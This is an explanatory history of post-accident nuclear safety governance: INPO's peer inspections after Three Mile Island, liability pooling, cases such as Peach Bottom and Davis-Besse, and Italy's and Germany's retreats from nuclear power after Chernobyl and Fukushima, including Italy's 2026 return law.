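Utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, but the accident changed how they ran the ones they had. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of engineers into every American nuclear plant and tells the owner's chief executive what they find. No law required utilities to join or pay, but *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that by the end of 1980 every utility operating or building a plant had joined. By 1985 the institute had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million.

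### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Jimmy Carter set up the commission two weeks after the accident. Its chairman, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The twelve members reported at the end of October 1979. They found that the operators at Three Mile Island had met the NRC's training requirements, but that the training prepared people mainly for normal operation. The NRC set no minimum level of education, and a candidate could fail the emergency procedures section of the licensing examination and still pass. During the accident, the instruments showed the water level rising in one part of the cooling system while the pressure fell. The manufacturer's training simulator could not reproduce that combination.

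The industry also had no reliable way to pass lessons from one plant to another, as the earlier fault at Davis-Besse had shown. The commissioners wanted the industry to study faults at every plant, set its own safety standards and arrange independent evaluations. They named INPO, which the utilities were already setting up, as a body that might do this, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

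The political scientist Joseph Rees later sorted the commission's recommendations into four themes, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists as management involvement, normative systems (shared standards of conduct), learning from experience, and professionalism. It is much harder for a regulator to write a rule that makes managers curious about other companies' mistakes than to order a utility to install a second pump and check that it is there.

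### Why utilities moved first

The utilities began organising within weeks of the accident. Selby, chairman of the Michigan utility Consumers Power, described their efforts in a late 1979 speech, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*. In April, at the initiative of a trade association, eight senior executives formed an oversight committee. The committee asked the Electric Power Research Institute to find out why the accident had happened. The institute's analysts worked from instrument charts and computer records rather than anyone's memory, and identified about two dozen contributing factors. If almost any one of them had been slightly different, the reactor would have escaped damage. Another trade association convened a second committee, which decided that plant operations needed a permanent institution and proposed INPO. Executives from Duke Power and the Salt River Project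 led the planning.

Selby thought that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life", and that a weak response would further unsettle the many Americans whose confidence was already badly shaken. He also worried that the NRC might try to correct all two dozen factors if the industry left the response to regulators, although only a few mattered much and some remedies could conflict with others. He believed that regulation had less effect on real safety than the utilities' own efforts. *Industry response to Three Mile Island*, a 1979 article in the Electric Power Research Institute's journal, described the same "self-help approach". The utilities accepted regulation but claimed the main responsibility for design, operation and financial risk. So they acted partly to protect the public and partly to keep control of their plants.

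Membership in INPO was voluntary, but utilities also had a financial reason to join. They were arranging new insurance against the financial consequences of an accident, and Selby expected participation in INPO to be a condition of getting it. Under that condition, a company that stayed out would have had trouble insuring a plant worth a billion dollars.

### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known explanation of why this arrangement held together, Rees argued that after Three Mile Island each utility's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country. A serious accident anywhere could turn the public, Congress and the NRC against every reactor, including the well-run ones. Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and called the result "communitarian regulation", in which the companies developed a shared industrial morality and pressured one another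 to follow it.

If each of the country's 69 reactors was equally likely to have the next serious accident, a utility with one of them could remove only a sixty-ninth of the danger by running it perfectly. The other 68 belonged largely to companies it had no authority over. The utility therefore had a selfish reason to pay for inspections of other utilities' plants and to accept inspections of its own in return.

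Most utilities were also local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a company lost little by showing its methods to another. This matters for later proposals to copy INPO in the AI industry.

The industry had recognised the shared danger in the 1950s, but it built nothing like INPO until the accident made that danger believable to chief executives. In the spring of 1979 other owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors had to shut them down for modifications and buy electricity elsewhere, although nothing had gone wrong at their plants.

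### The bill for someone else's accident

A federal law also makes reactor owners pay for one another's accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure the public would be compensated for accidents and, as the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains, to encourage private investment by capping what an owner could owe. Each site carries its own insurance against claims from the public. Under 1975 amendments, if claims exceed that insurance, the owners of all the country's large reactors must help pay the rest.

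In 1979 the most an owner could owe was $5 million per reactor for each accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the charge at $158 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the sum available after an accident is

95 × $158 million + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion,

where the $500 million is the insurance of the site that had the accident. A 5 per cent surcharge can raise the charge to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at a plant it had never visited, although the law spreads the payments over several years. The owner of San Onofre 1 in California is still liable for the charge, according to the NRC, even though the reactor no longer operates.

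The original charge was too small to explain why utilities founded INPO. It was $5 million, at most half a per cent of the $1 billion or more the accident was expected to cost the plant's owner. The plant's own insurance easily covered the public's claims after Three Mile Island, and no owner has ever had to pay the shared charge. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, and after inflation it is now about seven times what it was in 1979. The law has since strengthened a common interest utilities had already recognised for other reasons.

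### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years and watches people work. Some of its members come from other utilities. INPO has 300 staff of its own and about 60 on loan from the industry, according to Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an interview with an INPO executive. A shift supervisor from another company knows which shortcuts a tired crew will take, and goes home with ideas for his own plant. The team judges the plant against a standard of excellence, which is higher than the NRC's legal minimum. INPO's members help draft the standards, but INPO makes the final decision, according to Wallace (2011) in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*. Wallace had been vice chairman of Constellation Energy, which owned several reactors.

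The team writes up each serious shortcoming as an "area for improvement", with its causes, and INPO checks that the plant deals with it. The report is confidential, so staff can admit mistakes to the visitors without having them repeated in a newspaper or in court. INPO also sends all its members accounts of important faults and recommends what to do about them. Nobody sent a warning of this kind after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977.

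INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating matters because others in the industry see it. At an annual conference attended by leaders from every member company, Zack Pate, INPO's president at the time, showed the chief executives each company's rating beside its name. A chief executive could explain away a long technical report more easily than a poor rating that his peers had seen.

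A bad rating also costs money, because it affects a plant's insurance premium and the coverage it can get. If the chief executive still does nothing, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, which can replace him. Wallace lists leadership changes and plant shutdowns among the possible results. INPO itself cannot fine anyone or withdraw a licence, so its power depends entirely on people with that authority.

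This system took years to develop. According to Wallace, some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives reviewed the institute and responded by giving it more authority.

### The shutdown of Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant is downriver from Three Mile Island. According to a chronology compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO evaluators concluded in December 1985 that the plant's performance was still declining. They listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved the way people did their jobs. In January 1986 Pate wrote to the company's chairman, Lee Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low" and would not improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change. Five months later an NRC report still described the operators as well qualified, with a positive attitude towards safety.

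INPO's inspectors had therefore judged the plant more accurately than the regulator, but their warning had little effect. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on shift, playing video games and fighting with paper balls and rubber bands.

INPO returned in October and found that the company had done little to hold its managers to account. In one control room, 22 of the 23 drawings that the evaluators checked were out of date, and the plant had more than 6,000 open maintenance requests. Philadelphia Electric proposed a reorganisation, but Pate dismissed it in January 1988 because it left mostly the same managers in charge. He called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president resigned in February and Everett retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert described Everett's retirement as a direct result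 of INPO's criticism. In September the board decided not to obstruct shareholders who were suing both men for mismanagement. The utilities that owned shares in the plant also sued. The NRC approved a restart in April 1989, after a shutdown that the company said had cost it $300 million.

INPO's private pressure had failed for more than a year while the plant was running and earning money. The NRC then ordered the plant closed, and replacement electricity cost an extra $5 million a month. The order gave the board a reason to listen to INPO, whose pressure led to the removal of two executives within months.

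### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American plants have improved a great deal since INPO began its work. Wallace compared a typical plant in the 1980s with one in 2011. The capacity factor, a plant's output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year, rose from 63 to 91 per cent. Automatic emergency shutdowns, or scrams, fell from seven a year to none, and workers' radiation doses fell to a sixth of their earlier level. But Wallace admired INPO, and the capacity factor is a more direct measure of a plant's earnings than of its safety.

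David and colleagues made a more careful study of 47 reactors that had started commercial operation before 1976. They looked at unplanned outages, more than 70 per cent of which began with a scram. A scram at high power puts severe stress on equipment, and a second failure at that moment can turn a fault into an accident. Simple counts of outages can mislead, because a reactor that is shut for a year has no chance to fail. The economists therefore estimated the risk of an outage at each moment while a reactor was running:

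risk at time *t* = *h*(*t*) × exp(*a* + *bx*)

Here *t* is the time since the reactor last started up, and *h*(*t*) is a pattern of risk common to all reactors. The term *x* covers details such as the length of the previous outage and the time since refuelling, and *b* is their weight. The term *a* varies by reactor and period, so a fall in *a* means the reactor has become less likely to fail in otherwise similar conditions.

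Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91. Individual reactors varied widely, and most of the improvement came at reactors that had started with a high risk.

| Reactor | Risk in 1976–79 | Risk in 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 2.13 | 0.89 |
| Brunswick 2, North Carolina | 2.03 | 0.60 |
| Peach Bottom 3, Pennsylvania | 1.27 | 0.95 |
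| Peach Bottom 2, Pennsylvania | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Prairie Island 1, Minnesota | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania | 0.25 | 0.37 |

*Risk of an unplanned outage, where 1 is the average for all 47 reactors in 1976–79.*

Before the accident, Palisades, which belonged to Selby's own company, had the highest outage rate of the 47 reactors. Three Mile Island 1, the twin of the reactor that melted, had the lowest. A low outage rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an owner is ready for a serious accident, even if a fall across the whole industry is good news.

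The study does not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every utility joined within about a year, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC introduced its own reforms at the same time. David and colleagues describe the effort as led by the NRC, whose closer monitoring kept several plants shut for years in the late 1980s. Most of the fall in risk came after 1985, when INPO had gained authority over its members, but by then the NRC was also becoming stricter and operators had more experience.

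INPO's contribution is easiest to see in training, because accrediting training programmes was one of its main jobs. American utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988. The number of people working in training grew eightfold over the decade, while the number of operating reactors grew by two-thirds. But the NRC was also demanding better training, so INPO may not have been responsible for all of this growth.

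Some separate evidence suggests that regulators matter. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licences took the NRC longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. Longer reviews may have made the plants safer, although the correlation does not prove it.

Profit became another possible cause of safer operation from the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies whose income depended on market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold and those that were not. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold, and they also generated more electricity. INPO inspected both groups, so its work cannot easily explain a difference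 between them. In a summary for general readers, Hausman argues that managers in a competitive market gain by avoiding incidents, because a plant earns nothing while it is shut down.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) found problems in the data and methods of this research. Once these were corrected, the effect of the sales on emergency shutdowns was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. The sales did not noticeably harm safety, but the evidence that they improved it is weak.

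INPO probably helped, since it worked directly on training and on sharing lessons, two of the main weaknesses the Kemeny Commission had identified. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998, which Camacho describes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), modelled INPO's effect on American plants and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. The size of the effect is harder to estimate, because the NRC was reforming its own oversight in the same years.

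### Secrecy, the NRC and Davis-Besse

Critics object that people who live near a plant cannot read INPO's reports on it. In January 1986 Pate warned Philadelphia Electric's chairman by letter that poor practices at Peach Bottom could spread contamination beyond the site. In 1988 Pennsylvania's governor, Robert Casey, ordered the company and INPO to hand over their files. The company appealed, and the state got access only through a settlement in 1989. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued for INPO reports that the NRC held. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

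INPO's defenders reply that publication would end the candour the inspections depend on. Wallace adds that INPO and the companies keep the NRC informed. This is a reasonable defence as long as the NRC acts on what it learns, but the public has to trust two organisations whose exchanges it cannot see.

Other critics doubt that the NRC is strong enough to back up a private inspector. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this case in the 1990s in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, which counted 389 high-priority safety improvements that plants said they had made but the NRC had not verified. The title comes from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had in effect left the industry to regulate itself. Supporters answer that the NRC and INPO do different work. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that they are "complementary", and that the NRC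 has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

But each body now relies on the other. INPO needs the threat of an NRC shutdown, as Peach Bottom showed. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended those plans by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. He describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the NRC becomes a weaker threat, INPO may lose some of the influence that Nieh is counting on.

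The most serious failure came at Davis-Besse, where workers in March 2002 found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years despite repeated visits from INPO and the presence of the NRC's resident inspectors. The NRC had also let the owner postpone an inspection that would have found the damage sooner.

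INPO responded by sending every member an account of the failure with recommendations. In 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture, under which managers should question good results and put safety ahead of production. Its defenders can point out that no American reactor has melted down since 1979. This defence is fair, but INPO's changes amount to an admission that its earlier visits had not looked hard enough at how managers made decisions. The NRC's performance indicators for Davis-Besse were good before the discovery, as was the outage record of Three Mile Island 1 before 1979.

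### From Atlanta to the rest of the world

Chernobyl convinced reactor operators in other countries, too, that an accident at one plant could harm them all. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises peer reviews across borders and circulates lessons from accidents and faults. INPO runs its Atlanta centre, whose territory includes plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and some in China. Jeff Place, the INPO executive Gallier interviewed, said INPO helps WANO largely to reduce the risk that poor performance abroad will harm the plants INPO looks after.

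WANO has a harder task than INPO. Its members answer to many different regulators and have no common insurer or liability fund, so a company that ignores a review has less to fear. Politics can also disrupt it, as when several utilities moved from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war between Russia and Ukraine. Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, belonged to WANO. After the accident there, the association made its reviews more frequent and gave more attention to severe accidents.

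### The start-ups that have not joined

INPO can no longer assume that American reactor companies will join it. Dozens of companies, many with founders from Silicon Valley, want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho reported in April 2026 that, of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources had joined even INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo said it hoped to join that programme within the year. Three others said they might join one of INPO's programmes but did not commit, and four did not answer. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

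The start-ups have some good reasons to hesitate. INPO developed its methods for large water-cooled reactors, and a company with a few dozen employees cannot easily spare engineers to inspect other people's plants. New designs are also commercial secrets, which the old monopolies rarely had to protect from one another, so INPO has signed non-disclosure agreements with some developers. Place told Camacho that a simple scram costs a utility about $10 million, so better operation pays for itself. But a company that has never run a reactor has not yet seen that benefit.

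Rees's argument applies unequally to these companies. An accident at a small new reactor could damage the prospects of about 94 operating ones, whose owners have far more to lose than a start-up that has designed its only reactor but not built it. The Price-Anderson charge does not correct this imbalance, because the owner of a reactor under 100 megawatts would pay nothing towards an accident elsewhere.

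In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to gain full membership of INPO. It is building a 345-megawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. Its admission is limited evidence about the other start-ups, because TerraPower already belonged to the supplier programme and its reactor is large enough to incur the Price-Anderson charge. It is also seeking its licence under NRC rules that require approved training, which INPO accredits. The companies in the pilot programme are getting their first authorisations from the Department of Energy, and Place told Gallier in January that INPO had not decided what support, if any, it would give them.

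## How did a Soviet accident end Italy's nuclear programme?

Italy had three working reactors when Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and in July 1990 its government ordered the last two closed. American utilities had responded to their own accident by inspecting one another's plants, but Italy gave up nuclear power. Between the accident and the closures, Italians voted on three nuclear questions, and more than 70 per cent voted Yes to each. None of the three banned nuclear power or ordered a plant to close, and governments made those decisions afterwards.

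### Italy's reactors in early 1986

The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, a history by an industry body, gives the type, capacity and fate of each plant.

| Plant | Type | Net capacity (megawatts) | Early 1986 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garigliano | Boiling water | 150 | Out of use | Closed in 1982 |
| Latina | Gas-cooled | 153 | Working | Closed in December 1987 |
| Trino | Pressurised water | 260 | Working | Closed in July 1990 |
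| Caorso | Boiling water | 860 | Working | Closed in July 1990 |
| Montalto di Castro | Boiling water | 2 × 982 | Under construction since 1982 | Converted to fossil fuels |
| Trino 2 | Pressurised water | 2 × 1,000 | Planned | Work stopped in December 1987 |

The three working reactors had a combined capacity of 1,273 megawatts. In 1966 Enel, the state electricity company, had announced a target of 12,000 megawatts by 1980. No reactor had started up since Caorso in 1978.

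Local councils were the main obstacle to building nuclear plants, according to *L’ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano* (Labbate, 2025), a history that draws on government archives. A 1973 law gave regions and municipalities a part in choosing sites for power stations. Parliament meant the law to speed up construction, but councils refused permits and slowed it down. A second law, in 1975, gave a region fifty days to name at least two possible sites for a nuclear plant, after which parliament could choose, but the refusals continued. In January 1983 parliament allowed CIPE, a committee of economic ministers, to pick a site itself if the local authorities missed their deadline, and offered money to places that accepted a plant.

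Fears about nuclear safety had grown well before Chernobyl. In July 1976 a chemical factory at Seveso, near Milan, released a toxic cloud that poisoned residents and killed thousands of animals. Opponents of nuclear power used the accident to show what one at a reactor might do. Protests increased again after Three Mile Island. Cost was also a problem, because a nuclear plant cost about twice as much as a fossil-fuel plant of the same capacity. While Enel waited for nuclear sites, it kept building oil-fired plants.

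The government still wanted more reactors. Its 1981 energy plan called for three new plants, one each in Piedmont (at Trino), Lombardy and Puglia, with two 1,000-megawatt reactors of a standard design at each. An updated plan in March 1986, a month before Chernobyl, called for a further increase. The World Nuclear Association says parliament adopted the updated plan, but Labbate's archival references show that CIPE, the government's economic planning committee, approved it.

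### What Italians voted on in 1987

Under Article 75 of the Italian constitution, 500,000 voters can demand a referendum on repealing all or part of a law. This "abrogative" referendum can only remove existing rules, so voters cannot use it to create a new one, such as a ban. The result is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes.

The turnout rule gives people who want to keep a law a reason to stay at home. Suppose 40 per cent of the electorate would vote Yes to repeal and 15 per cent would vote No. If both groups vote, turnout is 55 per cent and the law is repealed. If the No voters stay at home, turnout is 40 per cent and the law survives.

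The small Radical Party had called for a referendum on nuclear power since the late 1970s, but in 1981 the Constitutional Court ruled a proposed question inadmissible. Campaigners filed three new requests within two weeks of the Chernobyl explosion, and in August 1986 they delivered about 950,000 signatures for each. The government did not object, and the court admitted all three in *Sentenza 25/1987* (1987), which sets out what each would repeal. Italians voted on 8 and 9 November 1987, and the Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali's *Referendum popolari* gives the official results.

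| Subject | What a Yes vote would repeal | Yes (% of valid votes) | Yes (% of electorate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siting | CIPE's power to choose a site for a nuclear plant when local authorities had not done so in time | 80.6 | 45.7 |
| Payments | Payments to municipalities and regions with power stations, mainly nuclear and coal-fired ones | 79.7 | 44.9 |
| Foreign projects | Enel's right to join foreign companies in building and running nuclear plants | 71.9 | 41.0 |

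The official figure for the last result is 71.86 per cent, which WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, gives as 71.8. Turnout was 65.1 per cent, which l'Unità (1987), the Communist Party's newspaper, called the lowest in forty years of the Republic. About 13 per cent of the ballots were blank or spoiled, compared with 3 per cent in a referendum on wages two years earlier. Italians were also voting on two questions about the justice system, with almost the same turnout, so the turnout figures do not show how many people came to vote on nuclear power.

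The law set the payments for new nuclear plants at 12,000 lire per kilowatt, so the municipalities around a 2,000-megawatt plant could expect 24 billion lire, plus half a lira for every kilowatt-hour it later generated. Without this money, a council had much less reason to accept a reactor, and it could again hold up a site for years because CIPE could no longer overrule it.

These repeals made new sites very hard to find, but they did not affect reactors that were already running, and Montalto and Trino 2 already had sites. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported the result as a vote against expanding the nuclear programme. The Socialist Party had campaigned for a Yes in all three votes, yet one of its policy documents described the referendums as being about the safety of nuclear power, not a choice for or against it.

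### From the vote to the last closure

Parliament had reacted to Chernobyl long before the referendum. On 3 June 1986 the Chamber of Deputies froze the new energy plan until the government had held a national conference on energy and safety, and the Senate followed nine days later. Environmental groups boycotted the conference, which took place in February 1987. Most of the experts who attended wanted to keep nuclear power, and the government reaffirmed its plan.

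According to Wilko Graf von Hardenberg, a historian writing for the Environment & Society Portal, the Socialists and Communists had traditionally supported nuclear power but joined the Yes campaign after Chernobyl. The Christian Democrats, the largest party in government, feared losing votes and told their supporters to vote according to their consciences. Only the Republicans and Liberals, two small parties in the governing coalition, remained openly in favour of nuclear power.

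According to Labbate, the Socialists had wavered on nuclear power before Chernobyl. Their leader, Bettino Craxi, had raised doubts about reactor safety in 1976, and the party abstained on the nuclear part of the energy plan in 1977. In early 1979 some of its leading members proposed a three-year moratorium. But Craxi became prime minister in 1983, and two years later his government promised to speed up the energy programme. So Chernobyl gave the Socialists a reason to return to an older position while they were competing with the Christian Democrats inside the coalition. The Greens also did fairly well in the general election of June 1987, five months before the referendum.

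The new government, under the Christian Democrat Giovanni Goria, responded to the vote with a compromise. According to ARERA, the energy regulator, CIPE suspended work on the nuclear part of Montalto before officials had formally declared the result. In December Latina closed and work stopped at Trino 2. The government also suspended plans for further reactors but did not intend to abandon nuclear power. Its industry minister, the Republican Adolfo Battaglia, wanted to keep a "limited nuclear presence" in research and electricity production. On 18 December the government made this policy a matter of confidence, meaning it would resign if it lost, and the Chamber approved it.

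The compromise lasted less than three months. Montalto was nearly complete, and the Corriere della Sera had reported that Enel was asking who would repay it 6,550 billion lire if Italy left nuclear power. The government had promised to decide by the end of January whether to convert the plant to gas, but let the deadline pass to avoid a fight with the Socialists. On 10 March 1988 it decided to reopen the construction site. The Socialists objected, and Goria resigned the next day.

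His successor, Ciriaco De Mita, led the same five parties and kept Battaglia as industry minister, but told the committee drafting the next energy plan to drop nuclear power as a source of electricity. When the committee finished in June, it still judged nuclear power "indispensable" for meeting European energy targets. De Mita's plan relied on gas and coal instead. It aimed to cut oil from 59 to 45 per cent of energy use by 2000, while raising gas from 21 to 28 per cent and coal from 10 to 16.

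A decree in August 1988 ended the nuclear project at Montalto, and parliament made the decision permanent the following February. L'Unità (1989) reported that the government had used confidence votes to force through the project's replacement, a 3,300-megawatt plant able to burn several fuels. In June 1990 the Chamber debated motions to close Caorso and Trino (Camera dei deputati, *Seduta del 12 giugno 1990*, 1990), and CIPE ordered both to close the next month. According to a history in the journal Altronovecento, Latina had already stopped in 1986 and Trino in 1987, so Italy was producing little nuclear power by the time it formally gave it up.

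### How much was due to Chernobyl?

Italy would probably not have built most of the reactors in its 1986 plan even without Chernobyl. It had missed its 1980 target by about 90 per cent, and three laws in ten years had failed to overcome local resistance. Councils also refused permits for other kinds of power station. In February 1989, after the dispute over Montalto's reactors had ended, the nearby town of Civitavecchia was preparing a general strike over pollution from Enel's fossil-fuel plants. Local resistance alone could have delayed the reactors planned for Lombardy and Puglia for years.

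It does not explain why Italy closed plants it already had. Before April 1986 the government was planning to add reactors, and there is no sign that it meant to shut any of the three in operation. Caorso was only twelve years old when it closed. Latina and Trino dated from the mid-1960s and had less to lose. At three-quarters of full output, Caorso and the two Montalto reactors would have generated

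2,824 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.75 ≈ 18.6 terawatt-hours a year,

or about 7 per cent of the electricity that Italy generated in 2024. Those three reactors are the clearest measure of what the programme lost because of Chernobyl.

The timing also suggests that the accident was the cause. Campaigners filed their requests twelve days after the explosion, and the Chamber froze the energy plan within six weeks. Hardenberg attributes the campaign's momentum to fear of the radioactive cloud that had spread from Ukraine. The same parties had kept approving energy plans after Three Mile Island, a much smaller accident on another continent. Italians took Chernobyl as a strong warning about nuclear power, even though Italy had no RBMK reactors, the type that exploded.

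But the accident did not make the closures inevitable, even after the referendum. Labbate concludes that giving up nuclear power was a purely political decision and the government had at least one alternative. The confidence vote of December 1987 supports him, since a month after the referendum the coalition had formally agreed to keep some nuclear power. It abandoned that policy because the Socialists would not accept Montalto and the Christian Democrats could not easily govern without them. A coalition that did not need the Socialists might well have completed Montalto and kept Caorso running.

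The opposing argument is that voters knew what they were voting for. Italian referendums could only repeal laws, so voters could not be asked directly whether to abandon nuclear power, and opponents had to attack the provisions that were available. Giovanni Berlinguer, the Communists' environment spokesman, argued that Italians had clearly decided to move beyond nuclear power and that the government had to respect that decision. This is a fair reading of the public mood but a weaker case for closing working plants, because fewer than half of the electorate voted Yes to any of the questions, and many of those who did had heard the Socialists describe the vote as one about safety.

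### The revival that ended after Fukushima

Parliament began to undo the 1987 referendum result in 2004, when a new energy law again allowed joint ventures with foreign companies in nuclear plants. That year, Enel bought 66 per cent of a Slovak company with four reactors. Silvio Berlusconi's government went further in May 2008, promising to start building reactors in Italy within five years. His economic minister, Claudio Scajola, called the earlier closures a "€50 billion mistake". Legislation passed in 2009 supported a plan for nuclear power to supply a quarter of Italy's electricity by 2030. Enel and the French company EDF formed a joint venture to study building at least four large French-designed reactors, with the first due to start running in 2020.

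Local opposition returned at once. Puglia, Campania and Basilicata passed laws against new nuclear plants, but the Constitutional Court struck those laws down in November 2010. Italy of Values, an opposition party, collected signatures for a referendum to repeal the new nuclear legislation. The court allowed it to go ahead in January 2011, two months before the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi.

The government tried to avoid the referendum. It announced a moratorium on the nuclear programme and then, according to Blitz quotidiano, added a repeal of all its rules for building reactors, which might have left nothing to vote on. But on 1 June Italy's highest court of appeal ruled that the referendum would go ahead. Berlusconi urged people not to vote, as World Nuclear News' *Italy says no* reports, and several ministers followed his lead.

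No abrogative referendum had reached the required turnout since 1995, and the most recent, in 2009, had drawn only about 23 per cent of voters. On 12 and 13 June 2011, turnout was 54.8 per cent, and 94.05 per cent of the valid votes were for repeal. That share overstates public support for repeal, because many supporters of nuclear power presumably stayed at home. But Yes voters made up 50.9 per cent of the electorate, enough to meet the turnout requirement even if every No voter had stayed away. In 1987, Yes voters had made up less than half of the electorate.

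Fukushima probably did much to bring people to the polls, but voters had other reasons to turn out. The ballot also included two questions on water services and one on a law that let ministers, including Berlusconi, avoid appearing in court. Turnout on the four questions differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Berlusconi's coalition had also just lost badly in local elections, and some analysts saw the result as a vote against him.

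The revival, which the Fukushima accident stopped in 2011, might have failed anyway because of its cost. Enel owned an eighth of Flamanville 3, a reactor under construction in France of the design it meant to build in Italy. Enel withdrew in December 2012 after the estimated cost rose to €8.5 billion, and recovered the €613 million it had contributed. An Italian programme that survived the referendum would have faced the same overruns with a less experienced workforce.

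### The 2026 law

Italy kept using nuclear electricity after it closed its plants, by importing it. In 2024 it imported 55.9 terawatt-hours of electricity from all sources, about a fifth of its consumption, mostly from Switzerland and France. Nuclear power made up about 5 per cent of the electricity Italy used. Giorgia Meloni's government has argued that new reactors would reduce this dependence on imports and help meet climate targets.

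Parliament has now approved a return to nuclear power. The Chamber of Deputies passed the government's bill on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51. The law then still needed the president's signature and official publication. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law gives the government twelve months to write detailed rules on construction, operation, waste and decommissioning, but does not authorise a reactor or choose a site. Il Giornale's *Via libera alle nuove centrali* (2026) reported that the government hoped to issue the rules by December, and Limoncelli's *Ritorno al nucleare* (2026) gives 2034 as the government's target for producing nuclear power again.

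The two referendums do not prevent this, because they repealed particular laws and left parliament free to pass new ones. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* makes the same point, but adds that the precedent still matters politically. Opinion has shifted since 2011. According to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026), a survey in June found about 55 per cent in favour of new kinds of nuclear plant, with support highest among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

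Paying for new plants and finding sites for them remain difficult. The government prefers small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories, but no company in Europe has yet shown that they work commercially at scale. Industry estimates put the cost of a 300-megawatt unit at €3 billion to €6 billion, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt. Michele Governatori of ECCO, a climate think tank, told ABC News that the new rules would reveal how little private investors wanted to pay for such plants. Italy also has no permanent storage site for the waste from its old reactors, and local communities are likely to oppose both a storage site and new plants.

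Opponents could try to repeal the 2026 law by referendum, as with the earlier laws, and Limoncelli reports that one was already under discussion in June. They would again need more than half of the electorate to vote. In 2016, when Italians voted on offshore oil and gas drilling, turnout was only 32 per cent.

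## Why did an accident in Japan close Germany's reactors?

At the start of 2011, Germany's 17 reactors supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. Less than five months after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a new law closed eight of them and set closing dates for the other nine. Italy had held a referendum after Chernobyl, but Germany's parliament made the decision without one, with the support of almost every party.

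Germany already had a phase-out, a legal schedule for closing all its reactors. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had introduced it in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures in December 2010, three months before the accident. The accident may therefore have done little more than restore an existing policy.

### Opposition from Wyhl to Chernobyl

In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in the state of Baden-Württemberg near the French border. The utility never built the reactor, and Wyhl became a model for protests elsewhere. A longer dispute was over nuclear waste. According to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026), the government of Lower Saxony wanted a permanent store for highly radioactive waste at the village of Gorleben. The village became a symbol for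 hundreds of thousands of opponents of nuclear power, and the state never got its store. The Greens, founded as a party in 1980, campaigned against nuclear power in elections.

Chernobyl spread the opposition much further. Radioactive rain fell on southern Germany, and officials warned people about fresh milk and leafy vegetables. A few months later the Social Democrats (SPD), who had supported nuclear power when they governed in the 1970s, resolved to abandon it. *Looking back*, from Clean Energy Wire, a news service on German energy policy, describes deep scepticism about nuclear power that had been especially strong since 1986.

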